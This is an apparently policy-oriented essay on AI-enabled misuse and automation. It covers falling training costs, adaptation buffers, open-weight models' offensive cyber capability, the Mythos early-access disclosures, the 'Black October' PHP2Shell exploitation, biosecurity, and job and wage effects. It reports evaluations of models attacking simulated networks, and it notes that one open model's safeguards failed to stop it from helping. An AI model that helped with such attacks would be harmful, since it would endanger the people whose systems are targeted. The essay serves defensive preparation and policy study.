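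The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. By 2022, as Pilz and colleagues note, a company called Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 at 10% of that cost. Training the most advanced models has meanwhile become more expensive. Leading developers benefit from the same improvements but have also kept raising their budgets, and the computation used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2010.

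When performance on a task has a ceiling, leading developers can't keep extending their lead. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress has hardly mattered since. Ceilings could be the normal case in a long interim before superintelligence, though Pilz and colleagues treat them as a complication. If frontier progress stalled, chips would probably still get cheaper, and attackers would catch up with defenders, who would no longer have a better model to use against them.

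In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the best models at any given time, as when officials want to know how close developers are to AGI. Officials can then watch a few companies with huge computing clusters. With a fixed-capability target, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid, the number of people to watch grows every year. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to worry about anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

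A rough formula shows how long the fall in cost takes. Let C be the cost of a capability when someone first develops it, b the attacker's budget, and g the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the cost is C divided by g to the power t. Setting this equal to b gives:

t = ln(C/b) / ln(g)

For a capability that first costs $100 million, the waiting times are:

| Attacker's budget | Cost falls threefold a year (g = 3) | Cost falls sixfold a year (g = 6) |
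|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| $100,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |
| $10,000 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

The slower rate is close to past rates. The ImageNet figures imply a g of about 3.8, and Mosaic's claim about GPT-3 implies about 3.2. Neither rate has to continue, but a capability would stay out of reach for a whole interim only if its cost fell very slowly. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power available per dollar from AI chips doubled about every two years. If algorithms stopped improving and chips kept to that pace, a $100 million cost would still fall to about $98,000 in twenty years.

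Attackers often don't have to train their own model, although all of this assumes that they do. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download it and pay only to run it. The wait then depends on how long open-weight developers take to match the frontier, currently a matter of months. Theft and leaks have the same effect, and nobody can recall a model once it has spread online. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) mentions that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

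### The adaptation buffer

If a dangerous capability is going to spread anyway, the time before it does is valuable. Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. It begins with a clear warning that the capability is coming and ends when the capability is widely available. In between, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Success requires that the defences be ready before the buffer ends. Suppose the warning comes at time w, wide availability at time a, and the defences take d to put in place. The condition is then:

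d ≤ a − w

Developers can delay *a* by keeping a new model private for a while. Researchers can bring *w* forward through better forecasts and tests, and Toner welcomes the trials in which AI companies measure how much their models would help someone make a biological weapon. Defenders can shorten *d* by arranging money, staff and authority before they know exactly which attack to expect.

A defence works only once people are using it. A software company might write a patch in a day, but customers can take months to install it. The difference between developing a defence and getting it into use is central to much of the evidence from 2026.

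### Three lines of protection for a power grid

Bernardi and colleagues organise the defences by dividing the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most work on the risks of advanced AI concerns the first two steps, for example training models to refuse harmful requests. At the later steps, avoidance can reduce dangerous use, defence can stop that use from succeeding, and remedy can limit the damage when it does succeed.

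Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. To avoid such an attack, governments could agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders, and could get better at spotting intruders before they do damage. The threat of punishment is probably the weaker measure because, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, small groups may fear retaliation less than states do.

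Defence includes using AI to find and patch flaws in the grid's software before the group can exploit them, and sharing warnings between companies. Much of it is routine security work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that caused alarm in 2026, and reported that the model could exploit systems with weak security. AISI advised installing updates regularly, controlling who has access, configuring systems securely and keeping full logs. An electricity company can do all of this without knowing which model its attackers will use.

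Remedy begins after the power has failed. Hospitals switch to backup generators, engineers follow a rehearsed plan for restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme spreads the losses. These measures are especially attractive over twenty years because they also help after attacks that nobody predicted and after storms.

None of these measures has to be very good by itself. Suppose avoidance prevents half of all attempts, defence stops half of the rest, and remedy halves the damage from those that succeed. Expected damage then falls by seven eighths. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the measures failing independently. An attack that also took down the phone network might defeat several measures at once.

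### How far behind are open-weight models?

The length of the buffer depends heavily on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the two kinds of test behind the estimate. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and web exploitation, at four levels of difficulty. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human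 expert roughly 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of seven months.

AISI puts less weight on the second result because it comes from fewer scenarios. The simulated network also had nobody defending it, so a real attack would probably be harder. But AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

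In November the evaluation company Vals AI found a gap that looks even narrower. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian article based on WIRED's reporting, describes tests on two simulated company networks. In the easier scenario, a model had to break in through a public website. In the harder one, it had to compromise one company and use that access to reach another. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only through a restricted programme, achieved about 81% of the objectives overall, and an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21.

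The prices differed much more than the scores. An attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with GPT-6 Sol. With $1,000, an attacker could make at least 330 attempts with the open model but fewer than 60 with the restricted one. For many crimes, a slightly less capable attacker who can make far more attempts is the bigger problem. Vals's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, points out that low prices also help companies test their own systems.

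Other tests show that a single figure for the lag can mislead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli firm A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications it had built for an experiment. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, ahead of all five commercial models tested. But AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that another Chinese open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was far behind at writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model's safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping.

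Open models already find planted flaws as well as many closed models do, but they still have trouble turning a difficult flaw into a reliable exploit. Defenders therefore seem to have somewhat longer to prepare for open models that can exploit such flaws than for ones that can find them.

### What early access did for defenders

Anthropic tried to create an adaptation buffer in April 2026 by launching Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American firms early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used the public record of software vulnerabilities to examine what happened after the launch.

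The study covers about 177,000 flaws disclosed between January 2024 and October 2026. Mosk compared 13 firms that had access with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms excluded, and measured how the difference between the groups changed after the launch. This method works only if the ratio between the two groups' disclosures would otherwise have stayed the same. The groups showed no sign of diverging before the launch, and a test using a false launch date a year earlier found no effect.

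Firms with access to Mythos more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, disclosing about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, despite the increase. Outside researchers, who earn bounties by reporting flaws, shifted to other companies' software. Those who had worked only on code from the firms with access reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. This side effect was useful because it sent human experts to code that Mythos had not reached.

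The share of the favoured firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, a drop of about two thirds. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell because the firms published many more flaws. Mosk reads the pattern as a sign that defenders were reaching flaws before attackers did, which may be right. The safer conclusion is that publishing so many flaws did not lead attackers to exploit more of them. This had been a concern because attacks on a flaw often multiply once it is public.

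The size of the gain also depends on the comparison. According to a summary of the paper in Mediafax, the gain is only about 40% when measured against 26 large non-Chinese firms. That figure may be too low, because Anthropic also gave access at launch to more than 40 organisations it did not name, and some of the 26 may have been among these. The figure from the comparison with Chinese firms may be too high, because those firms work under different disclosure rules and with weaker AI.

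It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the model itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence that it was ahead at finding flaws is weaker, because Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a big enough search with older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos found one more low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

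Whatever the cause, a group of notable organisations published around 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of the model's findings in open-source code and confirmed 90.6% as real.

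Large companies could absorb the extra work, but volunteers who maintain open-source software may not be able to. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that maintainers had fixed only 97 of the 1,596 flaws the project had reported to them. That count came within a few months of the launch, and maintainers commonly get 90 days to prepare a fix, so the proportion should have risen since. It still suggests that fixing flaws, rather than finding them, is now the slow step. If so, more help with fixes would benefit the volunteers more than another month's head start.

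### Black October

The strain became public in October 2026, which security workers named "Black October". Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in that month's batch. The previous record, set in September, was nearly 1,000, already about ten times the usual number. Attackers were known to be exploiting only one of October's flaws when the fixes came out. The US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities listed 26 of the more than 4,000 that Microsoft had recorded so far that year, so administrators who can't install every fix at once know which ones to install first.

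The most alarming case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that the security firm Calif used AI and human expertise to find the flaws and build working exploits in early August. Researchers had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz, which also found the flaws, said an attacker couldn't have used them, "at least, not a human one."

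Details of the exploit leaked before the fix was ready, Sundararajan explains in *Black October*, and volunteers did much of the patching. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. The PHP project released its fix on 21 October, and attempts soon ran into the millions. The UK government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) lists no official release with the fix for PHP 8.1 or earlier. For those versions, the PHP project published the code for a fix and some distributors packaged it, but a small business with an old website might never hear of either.

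The damage so far looks smaller than feared. *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, reports a campaign that took control of 24 firewalls in four countries, including two belonging to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Other confirmed break-ins were rare. An attacker has to adapt the exploit to each target, and in Hacktron's tests frontier models could do this in hours while open models failed. That gap probably protected many websites, but Hacktron expects it to shrink.

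A less famous case from the same weeks is a better guide to the next twenty years. The makers of Plex, a program for streaming media at home, fixed a chain of four flaws in early August. In October, more than two months later, attackers were still using those flaws to install hidden software on machines that didn't have the fix.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April. He had expected attacks to accelerate but not to jump suddenly, and cited the open-weight GLM-5.3, which in his view had reached Mythos's level with little visible change more than a month after its release. After October he largely stood by this, though nervously. His position is consistent with the modest number of confirmed break-ins. But if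 open models still fail at adapting hard exploits, GLM-5.3 is a weaker test of an open-weight Mythos than he assumed, and a few weeks is a short time to judge how criminals will use a new tool.

### Why biology is harder

Defenders of software have an advantage because they can change the thing under attack. A company can rewrite a faulty program in days and send the new version to millions of machines, but nobody can patch the human immune system that way. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, think a few weeks' head start might have been enough for the companies that used Mythos defensively. Governments would need far longer to prepare for biological threats, because they would have to develop vaccines, stockpile equipment and strengthen infrastructure.

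The capability may already be well advanced. AISI finds that AI models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. A person who wants to make a pathogen still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire skills that are hard to learn from text. In the one randomised trial so far, published in 2026, Hong and colleagues gave novices a series of laboratory tasks and found no significant difference in completion between those who had AI models and those who had only the internet. The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable trial with the models of 2026. Its result is somewhat reassuring about the models it tested, but it is little evidence about those that will run on laptops in 2030.

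If biological defences take years and open models trail the frontier by months, the condition d ≤ a − w can hold only when the warning comes long before anyone demonstrates the capability, so governments would have to act on a forecast. Toner argued that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of giving meaningful help.

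Several useful measures don't depend on AI. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which is a form of what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. Health agencies can monitor continuously for new pathogens to detect outbreaks early. They can also stockpile protective equipment and invest in Toner's other suggestions, including broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine.

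A long interim would help, since twenty years is enough time to put in place even defences that take many years to build. These defences would also protect against natural epidemics, so the money would not be wasted if AI turned out to help terrorists very little. But protective equipment expires, and after ten years without an attack, a finance minister will be tempted not to replace it.

### Nonproliferation or resilience

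In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue for nonproliferation as well as deterrence by sabotage. They would track advanced chips, guard the weights of dangerous models, and build in safeguards so that models refuse to help with attacks. They reason that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people, and that with so many potential attackers, somebody is bound to try.

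Toner accepts this account of the danger but rejects the remedy. Keeping a fixed capability away from terrorists indefinitely means controlling more people and smaller computers each year, so the controls become more invasive and less effective. Export controls that limit who can build the largest computing clusters are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, but Toner does not object to them because they are aimed at frontier AI.

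Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar case in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, with more emphasis on liberty. Serious enforcement would require governments to license models, restrict open-weight releases, and perhaps limit what researchers could publish. The American government tried something like this with encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. It restricted exports and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials later undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

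Kapoor and Narayanan's example from cybersecurity is closer to the present problem. Automated tools have long been better than unaided humans at finding flaws, and anyone could download them for free. The tools mainly helped defenders, because defenders had better access to their own systems and more money to spend on the search. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals and small public agencies to be at real risk this time, and want bug bounties and AI-assisted testing extended to these institutions.

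A supporter of nonproliferation can reply that this history is less reassuring than it seems, because society could recover from a crashed website and learn from it, but might not recover so easily from an engineered pandemic. Pilz and colleagues likewise think that some fields, such as biotechnology, may greatly favour attackers even when defenders have better models. They want governments to prepare ways to restrict dangerous capabilities in such fields before they spread.

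Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions on AI would gain a few months at most, so the urgent task is to prepare. But the value of a few months depends on how long the defence takes. A software company can write a patch in days or weeks, so a few months helps a great deal, and Glasswing showed that large firms can use such a head start. In biology, defences take so much longer that a few months would make almost no difference. Strict nonproliferation is therefore most attractive where short delays help least, and long delays are hard to achieve because the cost of a given capability keeps falling. In biology, strict controls would probably work better on the supply of DNA and other materials, which an attacker needs however cheap the models become.

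Much of the disagreement disappears once the two sides say how long they want restrictions to last. Toner supports keeping new models private for a time to lengthen the buffer, and reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want little more than a delay of a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan also grant that restricted access may help in the short run. The remaining disagreement is with those who, like Hendrycks and colleagues, want to prevent the spread indefinitely. That looks unworkable over twenty years, given the cost formula.

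Resilience has its own practical weakness, because it depends on many different people. Legislators must fund it, agencies must cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and water companies must act on the warnings they receive. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government isn't known for being good at this. They suspect that governments are tempted to restrict AI companies partly because the executive can do so alone, as it did when it briefly banned access to Mythos in June 2026.

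Toner's more damaging admission is that very fast progress could defeat adaptation altogether. Several new kinds of attack might arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and the danger of losing control of AI. Each would need its own defences, and the same officials and engineers would have to build them all at once. Even for a single threat, the buffer could prove too short if someone found a technique that suddenly made existing open models much better at hacking. Developers could not withdraw those models, and the warning would come too late. The case for resilience is thus strongest in a long interim, where new dangers are more likely to arrive one at a time. Even then, it depends on people starting work in the quiet years between attacks, when the threat feels less urgent.

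## Work and income when automation takes decades

An employer who replaces workers with AI is usually acting legally and for an ordinary reason, so governments can't treat automation as they treat a cyberattack. But they can influence how people move to other work and who pays for the move. A long interim makes this easier, because a workforce can absorb over twenty years a change that would overwhelm it in three. Slow automation still needs policy, because wages can stagnate for decades while output grows, and job losses that look trivial in the national figures can ruin a town.

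### How automation changes wages

Economists often study automation by the task, since most jobs combine tasks that machines can do with tasks they can't. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's (2019) model in *Automation and New Tasks*, firms assign each task either to workers or to capital, which includes machines and software. Automation moves tasks from workers to capital, which reduces labour's share of income (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, so firms produce more and want more workers for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Firms also create new tasks in which people have an advantage, as when computers created work for programmers. In the model, this reinstatement effect always raises both labour's share of income and the demand for labour.

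The average wage w is labour's share of income, s, multiplied by output per worker, y:

w = s × y

If automation lowers labour's share of income from 60% to 54%, output per worker must grow by more than 11% for the average wage to rise. A highly productive machine may raise output that much. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry particularly about "so-so" technologies, which displace as many workers but raise productivity much less because they are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace.

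From 1947 to 1987, automation in the United States reduced demand for labour by about 0.5% a year, while new tasks for workers raised it by about the same amount. Over the next thirty years, the reduction from automation grew to about 0.7% a year and the increase from new tasks fell to about 0.35%. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer these rates from changes in labour's share of income within industries, so anything else that altered those shares could distort the estimates.

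Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, apply the task approach to AI that might eventually do everything people can do. Wages in their model depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. A simpler model with invented numbers shows how the race works. Suppose that all tasks are equally necessary, and that one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker. People do a fraction s of the tasks, which is also their share of income, and there are k units of capital per worker. Then:

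y = (k / (1 − s))^(1 − s) × (1 / s)^s

| | Tasks done by people (s) | Capital per worker (k) | Output per worker (y) | Wage (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | 4 | 3.41 | 2.05 |
| After automation | 50% | 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| After more investment | 50% | 5 | 4.47 | 2.24 |

Automation raises output per worker by 17%, but the wage falls by about 2% because the same number of workers must share fewer tasks and capital has not yet grown to match. If capital per worker then grows by a quarter, the wage ends up 9% above its starting level. Slow automation gives investment time to catch up, which is the best economic reason to expect a long interim to be better for workers than a short one.

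Whether wages keep rising depends on how complex human tasks can get. Korinek and Suh find that wages may rise forever if there is always a large enough supply of harder tasks, but collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of tasks people can do and AI reaches it. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) summarises scenarios in which AI reaches that limit within 20 years and within 5. Either would end the interim, but people might not see the end coming. Ten years into the 20-year scenario, wages could still be rising, just as they could if harder tasks never ran out, so a decade of good wage growth would be weak evidence about the next decade.

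### A slow rate and an uneven burden

Suppose AI eventually displaces 30% of jobs. That is 1.5% of today's jobs a year if the losses are spread evenly over 20 years, or 10% a year if they are spread over 3.

The slower rate looks very different depending on which official measure of job loss it is compared with. In recent years the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of employers has put layoffs and discharges at a little over 1% of employment a month, or roughly 13% a year, including seasonal layoffs and people fired for poor work. The Bureau's survey of displaced workers counts only people whose employer closed, moved, ran short of work or abolished their position. It found 7.4 million of them for 2023–2025, according to Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026). That is about 1.5% of employment a year.

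| | Over 20 years | Over 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs displaced each year | 1.5% | 10% |
| US jobs displaced each year, out of about 160 million | 2.4 million | 16 million |
| Increase in all layoffs and discharges | About a ninth | About three quarters |
| Increase in displaced workers, on the narrower measure | About double | Nearly eight times as many |

Even slow automation would double the number of people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. The increase looks like ordinary variation when compared with all layoffs, but the narrower measure is closer to the kind of job loss automation causes.

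Job losses are also unlikely to be spread evenly across occupations. If they all fell on occupations that employ 40% of workers, those occupations would lose three quarters of their jobs over twenty years, shrinking by nearly 7% a year, even though the national rate would still be 1.5%.

Employers might not need to dismiss anyone. With a working life of about 40 years, around 2.5% of workers retire each year, so firms could cut 1.5% of jobs by not replacing some retirees. This would instead hurt people looking for a first job, who would appear in neither measure because they had no job to lose.

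### What has happened so far

Known job losses from AI are far below even the 2.4 million a year in the slow case. Goldman Sachs attributes 208,000 US job cuts to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023*. That is about 60,000 a year, a fortieth of the slow case. The count relies on the bank's own judgment of which cuts to attribute to AI, and it leaves out jobs that employers never advertised.

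The evidence on hiring is more worrying. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, and rank occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

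Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the same period, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, young people's employment fell by about 21% in the West and 7% in the South. The decline came from employers hiring fewer beginners, while the rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell. The decline was steepest in occupations where people mostly have Anthropic's Claude do tasks for them, and there was no similar decline where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

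Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all this, and economists have offered several other explanations. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, rejected the diagnosis made in an earlier version of the study. One alternative explanation is the rise in interest rates in 2022, but allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to them hardly changes the result. But allowing for education halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. It could also mean that AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

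The strongest rival explanation is remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, use records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations exposed to AI are mostly the same ones that people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77. High exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work, taken separately, each predict a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler consider both together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that beginners are harder to supervise and train remotely.

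Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same adjustment on the payroll data, and the gap shrank only from 18 to 15 points. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in junior hiring, so the disagreement probably comes from the data. Payroll records cover actual employees but overrepresent large firms, while online résumés and job advertisements cover more countries but measure employment less directly. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming suggests that remote work and AI acted together. Junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but remote work had split office jobs into routine pieces that AI could then take over.

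National surveys show a weaker pattern. From 2022 to 2024, the payroll data show a gap of 13 points, while the Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows one of 2 points, which could be chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the job market. They found none relative to earlier summers, or to older graduates and young people without degrees, but they did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work. The monthly household survey they used includes few recent graduates in any one occupation, so it could miss a moderate effect.

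Results from other countries are also mixed. In Germany, the ifo Institute found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by 14% since 2022, while total employment in those occupations grew. Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on young people in a study of all 27 member states, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that in Canada, hiring of people under 30 fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI than in jobs where AI could replace workers.

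Entry-level workers have clearly had a harder time finding office jobs in the United States since 2022. AI probably explains some of this, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) cites a study of 21,000 US firms in which the heaviest investors in AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% over the two years after adopting it. This doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because a growing firm tends to spend more on both software and people.

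People who do lose jobs are taking longer to find new ones. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, shows that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because workers are finding jobs more slowly, not because they are leaving or losing them faster. According to Infobae, Goldman Sachs found that people dismissed from exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer than others to find work and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be jobless a year later. The extra delay was longest for workers aged 35 and over. The official survey doesn't record who lost a job to AI, so Goldman had to guess, using a score based on occupation, industry and whether the employer had abolished the position.

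All of this happened while most firms were not using AI. In September 2023, only 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau they used it, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The share of firms reporting AI use on a newer, broader question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that pace, about six percentage points a year, reaching 90% of firms would take more than a decade. These figures are a poor measure of how heavily firms use AI, since a firm that uses a chatbot once a fortnight can count the same as one that has automated its accounts.

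Where workers use AI heavily, the gains in their own tasks are larger than the gains that reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. In the task model, only output that people want to buy counts towards the productivity effect. A programmer who writes code faster still has to wait for testing, decisions and customers. This protects jobs for a while but also limits the growth in output needed to pay for higher wages.

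### Two slow adjustments that went badly

In 2009 the economic historian Robert Allen used the term "Engels' pause" for the decades of the British industrial revolution in which workers gained little from growth. From 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Economists call the industrial revolution a success for workers because of the second period, but someone who started work at 15 in 1790 would have been 65 by 1840, when that period began.

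Allen's explanation resembles the race that Korinek and Suh describe. He argues that new technology increased the demand for capital faster than Britain could save, so profits grew while wages stalled until investment caught up. Other historians measure prices differently and find larger early wage gains. War and rapid population growth also held living standards down. Even so, the pause in wage growth shows that two generations may not be long enough for gains to reach workers automatically.

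The "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports into the United States around the turn of the century, is a better guide to local harm. Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that it eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. Even the higher figure is only about 0.15% of employment a year, a tenth of the slower rate in the AI example. But the losses fell heavily on towns that made furniture, toys, clothing and similar goods, and workers did not move away in the large numbers that standard economic models predicted.

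Those towns took a generation to adjust. In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor and colleagues followed individual workers to 2019. Employment in the affected places had more than recovered by then, but mostly because employers hired people who had been too young to work when the shock hit. Many of the new jobs were in low-paid services, and the share of residents in work was still depressed. Some economists object that cheaper imports and growing exports created jobs elsewhere, so the national loss was smaller. They may be right, but those jobs did little for furniture workers who didn't move.

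AI could do less damage than the China shock because office work is spread across many cities and educated workers move more readily. But it could do more damage if it takes entry-level office jobs. The China shock spared most of those jobs, which gave the children of factory workers an alternative to factory work.

### Supervising AI as a job

If automation removes old tasks over twenty years, people's work and income will depend heavily on what new tasks appear. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. People will monitor systems, correct them, and specify exactly what they should do. Specification can take much of the effort, as it does in outsourced software development. The change would be as great as the shift from manual labour to modern factory work, in which many people monitor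 and adjust machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect employers to pay for this work because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be commercially worthwhile.

Jobs involve more than their most obvious task. Truck drivers also inspect their vehicles, secure loads, guard valuable goods, talk to customers and make repairs. An AI that can drive on a motorway replaces only part of the job, and the rest will take much longer to automate.

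The prediction plausibly describes the work people will do, but it doesn't show that there will be enough of it. If one person can supervise AI doing the work of ten, demand for that work must grow tenfold before supervision alone can employ all ten. Supervision could also be automated. Narayanan and Kapoor's control methods include simple, reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones, and they describe end-to-end automation as an "ever-present temptation". They expect the risk of accidents to limit it, but they acknowledge that companies in many industries have neglected safety when other people bore the consequences, and they want regulation to help keep people in control.

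Work by Autor and Neil Thompson, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, suggests that pay depends on which tasks AI takes over. If AI does the routine parts of a job and leaves the expert judgement to people, the remaining jobs may be fewer but better paid. Wages may fall if AI does the expert parts and leaves people to monitor it.

The most serious objection, if the interim is long, is that supervisors need experience, which people have usually gained by doing junior work. A lawyer who can spot a bad contract has probably drafted hundreds. If firms give that drafting to AI and stop hiring beginners, they can manage for years with the experts they already have, and each firm can hope to recruit from others that still train people. But by the 2040s many of today's experts will have retired. The resulting shortage of supervisors would appear only in a long interim, and it would do harm unless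 AI had become good enough to work without them.

### Policies for slow and sudden displacement

Governments have tried most of the obvious remedies, though mainly on factory workers and in the United States.

| Policy | Cost in the United States | Whom it reaches | Pace it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for a particular industry | About $5,000 to $28,000 a person | Mostly low-paid applicants who pass a selection process | Slow |
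| Wage insurance | Up to $10,000 a person | People over 50 who took a lower-paid job after losing one to trade | Slow |
| Unemployment insurance | About $35 billion a year when unemployment is low | People who recently lost a job | Both, with longer benefits in a sudden shock |
| Lower taxes on labour, higher taxes on capital | Little, if the changes balance | Nearly all workers and employers | Slow |
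| $25,000 a year for every resident | About $8.5 trillion a year | Everyone | Sudden, and only with explosive growth |

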